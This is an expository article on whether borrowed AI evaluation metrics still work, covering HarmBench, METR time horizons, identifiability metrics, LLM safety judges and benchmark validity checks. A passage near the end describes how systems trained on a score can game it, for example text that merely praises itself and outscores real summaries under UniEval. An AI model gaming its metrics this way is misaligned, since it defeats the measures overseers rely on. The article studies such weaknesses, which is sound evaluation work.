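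Neither result shows which developer's models are safer. The same method produced no flags when comparing closed and open models, even though closed models passed 78% of items on average and open models passed 51%.

### Do the two studies conflict?

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues treat HarmBench as a measure of one trait, refusal strictness, while Stewart and colleagues conclude that it measures several. Most of the disagreement comes from what each study's method could detect. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated one trait per benchmark before looking for factors, so their main analysis couldn't have detected several traits within HarmBench. They also seem to have left out the copyright items, since 196 of the 296 items in their version are direct requests and the other 100 match the number of contextual items.

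With the copyright items excluded, the two studies' findings on HarmBench are nearly the same. Its direct and contextual items are closely related, and the small difference between them is hard to see when the comparison includes benchmarks for truthfulness and over-refusal. Similarly, algebra and geometry look like one ability when compared with reading, but like two when an examiner studies only the mathematics paper.

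The studies also used different models and judges, and Stewart and colleagues counted an answer as safe only if two LLM judges both gave it a perfect score. The number of traits each study found is therefore specific to its items, models and judges. Someone choosing a model to handle contextual requests should look at the contextual items, even if a broader analysis groups them under "refusal strictness".

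### Human time as a measure of difficulty

A θ of 1.2 means little unless you know which models it was calibrated on. METR, a non-profit that tests AI capabilities, gives its scale a familiar unit by replacing each item's difficulty with the time a skilled person needs for the task. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the resulting metric, the time horizon, which measures capability. Safety researchers track capability because more capable agents could do more harm without help.

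METR pays professionals to attempt software tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. AI agents then attempt the same tasks several times each. For each model, METR fits

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \beta\,\log_2 t,$$

where *p* is the probability of success and *t* is the human time. The 50% time horizon is the value of *t* at which *p* is one half, so log₂ *t* = α/β. With α = 3 and β = 0.5, the horizon is 2⁶ = 64 minutes. The same model would have an 80% horizon of only about 9 minutes.

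The horizon describes the task's difficulty, not how long the agent works, so the model may finish a 64-minute task in a few minutes. The model also doesn't necessarily have an even chance on every task of that length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks close to GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

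The original paper found that the leading models' time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's results in November 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that some capabilities were still growing exponentially. The update added tasks that take people far longer than the old ones. METR had considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable on the old set.

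### Does human time order tasks by difficulty for a model?

The formula assumes that tasks that take people longer are harder for AI, and that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on METR's data for 228 tasks and 26 models. They used IRT to estimate how difficult each task was for AI, then fit a flexible curve relating that difficulty to human time.

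Difficulty rose steadily with human time, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it was almost flat. A model whose horizon grows from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although METR's chart shows both as a tenfold increase. The flexible version also predicted held-out results better than METR's best method on all twelve measures that Nguyen and Fithian used, though for most individual models the improvement was within the margin of error.

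This kind of change moved estimates outside the existing error bars for some models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mostly models from the time of GPT-4. METR (2026) had considered such a change in March and thought this result unlikely. For the strongest models, the methods nearly agree.

Nguyen and Fithian's criticism leaves METR's trend largely intact. They don't dispute the exponential growth, and they find that human time predicts difficulty well across the full set of software tasks. When they plotted each model's rescaled IRT ability instead of its horizon, the chart almost exactly matched METR's. METR's numbers may therefore measure ability on these tasks well, even where "minutes of human work" describes those numbers poorly. Nobody knows whether tasks that take people weeks will follow the same line or include another flat stretch.

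The assumption fails on other kinds of task. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's finding that human time was only weakly related to AI success on questions about videos. Mertens and colleagues also found a weak relationship in a 2026 study of a broad range of paid work. A horizon calculated from such tasks would still be a number of minutes, but it would be of little use for predicting which tasks a model could do.

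### How precise is a horizon?

METR (2026) published a list of limitations in January, when its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Two months later, Ajeya Cotra of METR reported an estimate of about 12 hours for the next version, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). The intervals had widened because the old set had few tasks that the newest models couldn't do, and because the human times for many of the longest tasks were guesses rather than measurements.

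The growth trend in METR's time horizons is more robust than the individual estimates. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results to include uncertainty in human completion times. A consistent error in those times could move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting people's failed attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. An error that makes all tasks look twice as long doubles every horizon without changing the growth rate. An error that grows with task length would be more serious. This could happen if, for example, METR had given the hardest tasks to its best people, and the data available to ErnestScribbler couldn't rule that out.

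The choice of tasks also affects the trend. When METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, which was still within the error bars of the old estimate.

### Horizons outside the test

METR's tasks are mostly self-contained software tasks that a program can grade. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new employee or freelancer who doesn't yet know the project could do in two hours. It has found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve using a computer by looking at the screen. A 50% horizon is also a poor guide to work that has to succeed 98% of the time. METR thinks measuring horizons at 99% reliability would require about 300 varied tasks for each range of lengths and almost no grading errors.

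The November update added tasks that are harder to grade. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares METR's chart with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI at work. At 80% success, horizons extrapolated from METR's results were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of the gap may come from the extrapolation, since these horizons were estimated from a general index of AI capability rather than measured by METR. The rest is roughly what one would expect from METR's own warnings, because the companies' work is messier than the test tasks and depends on more background knowledge.

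The choice of tasks matters more at longer horizons. Most projects that take people months involve working with others, but METR notes in its January list that none of its tasks involved a conversation with a person. A "three-year horizon" could mean that an AI works for the equivalent of three years either alone or with a manager's regular feedback, and METR says its tasks don't determine which meaning is right.

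## Which checks would catch a borrowed metric that no longer works?

Simple tests exposed many of the failures described so far. One scored a policy that always answers "unsafe", and another gave a simulator the explanation of a different feature. The table below lists seven checks, roughly in order of increasing effort, that each test a different assumption. A metric that fails any of them can't support its claim as worded. The last column lists faults that a metric may still have after passing each check.

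| Check | Assumption it tests | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| State the claim and the metric's original conditions | The new data and use resemble the old ones | Whether the stated conditions really hold |
| Score content-free baselines | A high score requires the property | Whether systems beat the baseline for the right reason |
| Plant known changes | The score responds to what matters and ignores what doesn't | Errors that nobody thought to plant |
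| Test systems with known answers | The score gives the correct verdict | Whether real systems resemble the constructed ones |
| Compare with other measures | The score follows its construct more than other constructs or the test format | Whether the measures share a flaw |
| Predict outcomes outside the benchmark | The score matters in use | Whether the prediction holds when conditions change |
| Repeat the checks after training on the metric | Training has not broken the link between score and property | What the next round of training will do |

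### Conditions and noise

Identifiability metrics show why the conditions should be written down. They measure whether a network's internal numbers ("codes") recover the real quantities behind its data ("factors"). *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus et al., 2026) gives an example in which the data are sensor readings from an electrical circuit and the factors are temperature, resistance, current and voltage. It also reviews 62 papers, in which the most common metric was the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). MCC pairs each factor with a different code, choosing the pairs that give the highest average correlation, and reports that average.

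MCC works well if the factors vary independently, each factor has its own code, there are no spare codes, and there are many more examples than codes. A sparse autoencoder usually has far more codes than there are known factors, so it breaks at least the condition about spare codes.

To get a baseline, Joshi and colleagues replaced the codes with random numbers. MCC should then be close to 0, but in one setting with half as many codes as examples it was 0.83. Some random codes will correlate with a factor by luck, and MCC picks out the luckiest. For *m* codes and *n* examples, the expected score for noise is at least roughly

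$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln m}{n}}.$$

They advise against trusting MCC when *m*/*n* exceeds 0.1, but this ratio seems to be a poor guide. With 4,096 codes, the formula gives a random baseline of about 0.20 for 400 examples and 0.05 for 8,192, although the ratio is well above 0.1 in both cases. The score of 0.83 probably came from a very small sample. Their other recommendation, to calculate the random baseline for the actual numbers of codes and examples, is safer.

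### Damaging a text and watching the score

The missing-labels and extra-labels tests for neuron explanations damaged the labels, while *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) damaged the texts. It added one kind of error to human-written texts and failed a metric if the damaged texts did not score lower than the originals.

One of the metrics He et al. tested was MAUVE, which compares a collection of machine-written texts with a collection of human-written ones. MAUVE uses a language model to summarise each text as numbers. In passages of about 256 tokens, He et al. replaced ten consecutive tokens with random ones.

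| Position of the random tokens | MAUVE using GPT-2 | MAUVE using RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.961 | 0.969 |
| Start | 0.949 | 0.037 |
| Middle | 0.898 | 0.100 |
| End | 0.005 | 0.036 |

MAUVE summarizes a text using a language model's representation of its last token. With GPT-2, which was MAUVE's default model, that representation mostly reflects the text just before it, so nonsense at the start barely affects the score. A safety metric built the same way could miss a dangerous instruction in the first sentence of a reply.

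The study's formal rule counts any fall in the score as a pass, including the one from 0.961 to 0.949. He et al. still rightly list it as a blind spot. Anyone who plants errors should decide beforehand how far the score ought to fall. *LLM as a Meta-Judge* (2026) supports a finer version of the test, in which language models damage texts at six graded levels and the score should fall at each level.

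### Changes that should make no difference

A good score should also stay the same when nothing important has changed. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) tests LLM judges with edits that should reverse the verdict and edits that should not, such as new formatting or a paraphrase.

*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) tested judges by editing the safety policy instead of the text being judged. Five LLM judges read records of AI agents at work and decided whether each agent had followed the policy. Some edits reworded the policy but kept its meaning, which three annotators had to confirm unanimously. Another edit replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, which should change some "unsafe" verdicts to "safe".

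| Judge | Verdicts that changed on an identical rerun | Additional changes after an equivalent rewrite | Changes from strict to lenient policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1% | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3% | −0.8% | 59.0% |

Rerunning the unchanged prompt is essential because verdicts can change even without a rewrite. GPT-5.4-mini changed 7% to 9% of its verdicts after a typical rewrite and nearly as many when the prompt stayed the same.

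In Weng and colleagues' figures, the lenient policy changed at least four times as many verdicts as an equivalent rewrite did for every judge, excluding Gemini outputs that the software couldn't read. These results don't support their conclusion that judges react to real and cosmetic changes with comparable strength. Cosmetic changes can still disturb a close comparison. Moving the policy's exceptions to the front raised DeepSeek's rate of changed verdicts by 9.1 percentage points.

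### Systems with a known answer

A planted error shows whether a score moves in the right direction. Evaluators can check whether the score is also correct by testing the metric on a system with a known answer. Joshi and colleagues did this by writing the codes themselves instead of training a network, so a wrong score could only come from the metric.

MCC gave the maximum score of 1.0 to codes that copied just one of ten independent factors, because it scores only the pairs it can form. It also scored up to 0.97 for codes that each mixed several factors, if the factors were strongly correlated. Suppose one code is twice the temperature plus the current, and another is the temperature plus twice the current, with both factors on the same scale. If the factors have a correlation of ρ, then

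$$\text{MCC} = \frac{2+\rho}{\sqrt{5+4\rho}}.$$

This value is 0.89 when the factors are independent and 0.99 when their correlation ρ is 0.9. The codes are equally mixed in both cases, but when temperature and current rise together, a code that follows one also follows the other.

MCC can also be too low. If one code holds the sine of a factor and another holds its cosine, both are needed to determine the factor. MCC was about 0.85 for such codes and fell to about 0.65 when ten codes shared each factor, although together the codes still contained all the information about it.

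### Comparing benchmarks that should and should not agree

In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed the multitrait-multimethod comparison, which measures several traits, each by several methods. Two measures of the same trait should agree even if their methods differ, and they should agree more than measures of different traits that share a method.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, adapted it to 56 benchmarks and 53 models. They labelled each benchmark with a concept, such as reasoning, bias or refusal, and compared how the benchmarks ranked the models. They dropped eight benchmarks that barely separated the models or had formatting problems. Capability benchmarks with the same label usually agreed. Benchmarks for bias, refusal and the detection of unsafe content often correlated weakly, and sometimes negatively, with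 others that had the same label.

Desai and colleagues found that, among benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, sharing a scoring format (multiple choice, exact match or an LLM judge) predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as sharing a concept, with regression coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138. When they only distinguished LLM judges from all other formats, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and sharing a concept no longer predicted similar rankings. Two LLM-judged benchmarks may therefore agree because both use an LLM judge.

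The comparison can also suggest that a benchmark is mislabeled. BBQ is meant to measure social bias. One item mentions that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong, and the correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model that answers "John" may be biased or may just reason badly. BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). The label matters because BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new model.

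The evidence for relabelling BBQ is suggestive but not decisive. The bias benchmarks agree poorly with one another, so almost any benchmark that partly reflects general ability might fit better in another group. Desai and colleagues did not control for general ability, and they note that weak agreement can mean a concept has several valid senses. By contrast, the over-refusal benchmark OR-Bench clearly kept its label. Its average correlation with other over-refusal benchmarks was at least 0.52 higher than with any group of capability benchmarks.

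### Predicting something new

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tested a formal model that treats benchmark scores as noisy signs of a few underlying capabilities. After a transformation that stretches differences near 0 and 1, the score of language model *j* on task *i* is

$$y_{ij} = \sum_k \lambda_{ik}\,c_{jk} + \varepsilon_{ij},$$

where *c* is a capability, λ shows how much the task depends on it, and ε is error. The capabilities themselves depend partly on the model's size. This separates two explanations for a high score that a plain average combines.

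Kearns hid each of 19 reasoning tasks in turn, estimated capabilities from the other 18, and used those estimates to predict the highest fifth of scores on the hidden task. The average squared error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for an existing method that compresses the scores without a model of error, and 3.56 for predictions from model size alone. The difference between the two capability methods was not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and a single task accounts for about 70% of it.

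Even a clearer win would have shown only that tasks within one benchmark collection predict each other. A safety claim needs to be checked against an outcome outside the benchmark, such as how many harmful replies professionals find in a month of real conversations. The comparisons of personality questionnaires with behaviour come closer to this check, and most of the questionnaires failed those comparisons.

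### After a system has trained on the score

Training a system to raise a score rewards any way of raising it. He et al. found two weaknesses that such training could exploit, one of them in UniEval, a metric that asks a language model whether a summary is coherent, relevant and so on. A text that summarised nothing and only asserted that the summary was good scored 0.905, while genuine reference summaries scored 0.864.

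The second was a bias towards related models. When GPT-2 medium rated how probable other models' texts were, it gave text from a fine-tuned copy of itself a higher score than text from the larger GPT-2 (−17.5 against −19.1, where higher is better). OPT, a model from another family, ranked the two in the opposite order.

These tests reveal weaknesses that a system could exploit, but they don't show how often training finds them, because nobody trained a system against the metric. Chen's small scorer for feature explanations comes closer to showing this, since it learned from snippets with a position cue and did much worse without it. A team can check for this kind of learning by keeping some planted errors and known-answer cases out of training. If the score rises but results on those cases don't improve, the system has learned to satisfy the metric without getting better at what the metric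 is meant to measure.

### A detector of harmful advice, from start to finish

Suppose a chatbot answers questions about medicine and money, and a detector rates how likely each reply is to cause harm. The numbers in this example are invented. An LLM judge labels 2,000 replies, half of them as harmful, and the detector's AUC against those labels is 0.94.

The company claims that a version of the detector with a higher AUC is better at ranking harmful advice above sound advice in both fields. AUC suits a claim about ranking, but the company has only the judge's opinion of which advice is harmful, whereas radar engineers could find out whether an aircraft had really been there.

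The metric passes the check against content-free baselines. Ranking replies by length gives an AUC of 0.57, and counting drug and company names gives 0.61, both far below the metric's 0.94.

To test the metric with **planted errors**, the company shuffles the detector's scores among a random quarter of the replies. The AUC's margin above 0.5 should shrink by about a quarter, from 0.44 to 0.33. The AUC does fall to 0.83, and shuffling half the scores lowers it to 0.72, also as expected, so the metric passes this check.

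To test the metric against known answers, doctors and financial advisers write 100 pairs of replies for each field. The replies in a pair are identical except for one harmful change, such as a doubled dose or advice to put all retirement savings into a single company's stock.

| | Medicine | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies that the judge labels harmful | 94 of 100 | 41 of 100 |
| Detector's AUC with the judge's labels | 0.93 | 0.92 |
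| Detector's AUC with the professionals' labels | 0.91 | 0.66 |

The metric fails for advice about money. The company trained the detector on labels from the same judge, so both miss the same harmful replies, and each shared mistake counts as a success in the AUC. The two earlier checks could not reveal this because they also used the judge's labels. This failure is plausible in practice because Vishnubhotla and colleagues concluded that LLM judges are worse at recognising unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance than explicit harms such as violence.

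The company can now limit its claim to medicine or have advisers relabel the replies about money. New labels change the metric, so the company would have to repeat the earlier checks. Suppose the relabelled version passes them with an AUC of 0.88.

The company then ranks ten versions of the detector by this AUC. The ranking has a correlation of 0.70 with the number of planted mistakes each version finds in longer conversations, but only 0.25 with how well each version detects rude replies. Both correlations support the claim. In a month-long trial, professionals read the 500 replies that each of two versions rates most harmful. They find 120 harmful replies for the version with the higher AUC and 85 for the other, so the metric also predicts which version finds more harmful replies in use.

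If the company then trains the detector on the test replies, the AUC might rise to 0.95. The company should then ask the professionals for new pairs. If the AUC on those were still 0.88, the extra 0.07 would have come from training on the test replies.

### Would publishing the assumptions help?

Several proposals would have researchers disclose what a metric assumes. The form in *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* covers a metric's target property, its assumptions, its known failures and ways to game it. The example card, for the deletion test, includes a warning that a heatmap method could score well by marking pixels whose removal makes the image look unnatural.

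The example also shows that a form can introduce errors. The card describes this trick as producing a high deletion AUC, but a lower score is better on this test. The entry on redundant features has the same error. The form has no field for whether higher or lower is better.

*On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) reviews 257 papers from 1981 to 2024 and identifies 22 recurring concerns about evaluation. One is whether a metric still works when researchers move it to another task. None of the papers from 2022 to 2024 in the collection focused on this concern, although the collection is not exhaustive. Neither of the two conference checklists examined, from ACL and NeurIPS, covers it. The paper's own checklist does, by having researchers explain why the metric suits the task, "including any transfer from another task".

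To support a claim that part of a network causes a behaviour, researchers often copy activations into that part and show that the output changes. This is evidence of a cause only if the copying doesn't also switch on another, normally inactive route to the same output. In *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu ask researchers to say whether a claim is causal, name the strategy behind it, list its assumptions, test at least one, and explain what would follow if that assumption failed.

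Lin and Liu report that none of 30 papers had a section on these assumptions, but the coders saw only abstracts and basic details, which couldn't contain such a section. Their smaller audit is better evidence because it searched the main text of ten papers. It also found no dedicated section, though six papers discussed some assumptions.

None of these proposals includes evidence that disclosure changes what researchers do. *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* points out that similar cards for models and datasets became common. This shows that people will fill in forms, but not that they choose better metrics as a result. Dhar and colleagues caution that putting an item on a checklist doesn't mean anyone follows it, and Lin and Liu acknowledge that authors might supply boilerplate. A conference could test the effect of disclosure by giving the form to a random half of its authors and counting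 how many in each half report a content-free baseline.

### What the checks cost, and whether new metrics do better

Baseline and shuffled-score checks take minutes on data a team already has. Planted errors take more work when people must confirm that each edit does what it should, as Weng and colleagues' annotators did for 500 pairs of policies. Known-answer cases need experts in many fields. Desai and colleagues' comparison took about 1,050 hours on high-end graphics processors, but they released the data, so the developer of a new benchmark can run some of the same models on the benchmark and compare results using much less computing time.

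How much checking is worthwhile depends on what people will use the score to decide. For an early comparison of two research ideas, a stated claim and a baseline may be enough. If a company will use the score to decide whether to release a model, the score also needs to be checked on cases with known answers and against an outside outcome. Having experts write a few hundred cases costs little compared with the harm from a detector that misses most bad financial advice.

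Inventing a metric for the new setting avoids some inherited assumptions, but it doesn't avoid the checks. Weng and colleagues propose a "Judge Card" that reports a new metric, the Policy Invariance Score (PIS). It equals

$$1 - 5\,\bigl(0.4\,E + 0.3\,(1-R) + 0.3\,U\bigr),$$

with a minimum of 0. *E* is the rate of additional changes after equivalent rewrites (or 0 if that rate is negative), *R* is the share of strict-to-lenient changes in the expected direction, and *U* is the share of all changed verdicts that involve a clear-cut case and an equivalent rewrite.

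Calculating what *U* would be if verdicts changed purely at random reveals a problem with the metric. It would be about 0.30, because half the cases in the sample were clear-cut and three of the five kinds of rewrite were equivalent. A judge with no other fault would then score 0.55. GPT-5.6-sol scored 0.54 and is labeled "fragile" on its card, although it changed no more verdicts after equivalent rewrites than on reruns. Random noise could explain nearly all the points it lost.

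The scale also exaggerates the differences between judges. Weng and colleagues report that the best score, 0.70, is more than 20 times the worst, 0.03. But they chose the multiplier of 5 so that the worst score would be near 0.03. With a multiplier of 1, the same two results would be 0.94 and 0.81. They also publish the parts of the score separately, and those are more informative than the total.

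Older metrics sometimes do better than their replacements. Joshi and colleagues tested metrics against four requirements, including a score near 0 for noise. The long-established *R*², which measures how well a linear formula predicts the factors from the codes, fully met two, while T-MEX, introduced in 2025, fully met none. ROUGE-L also gave a low score to the fake summary that UniEval overrated (0.126, against 0.286 for the reference summaries). But ROUGE-L failed He and colleagues' test with shortened summaries, so replacing UniEval with it would fix one weakness and introduce another. Using both metrics and investigating when they disagree would catch more errors than relying on either alone.
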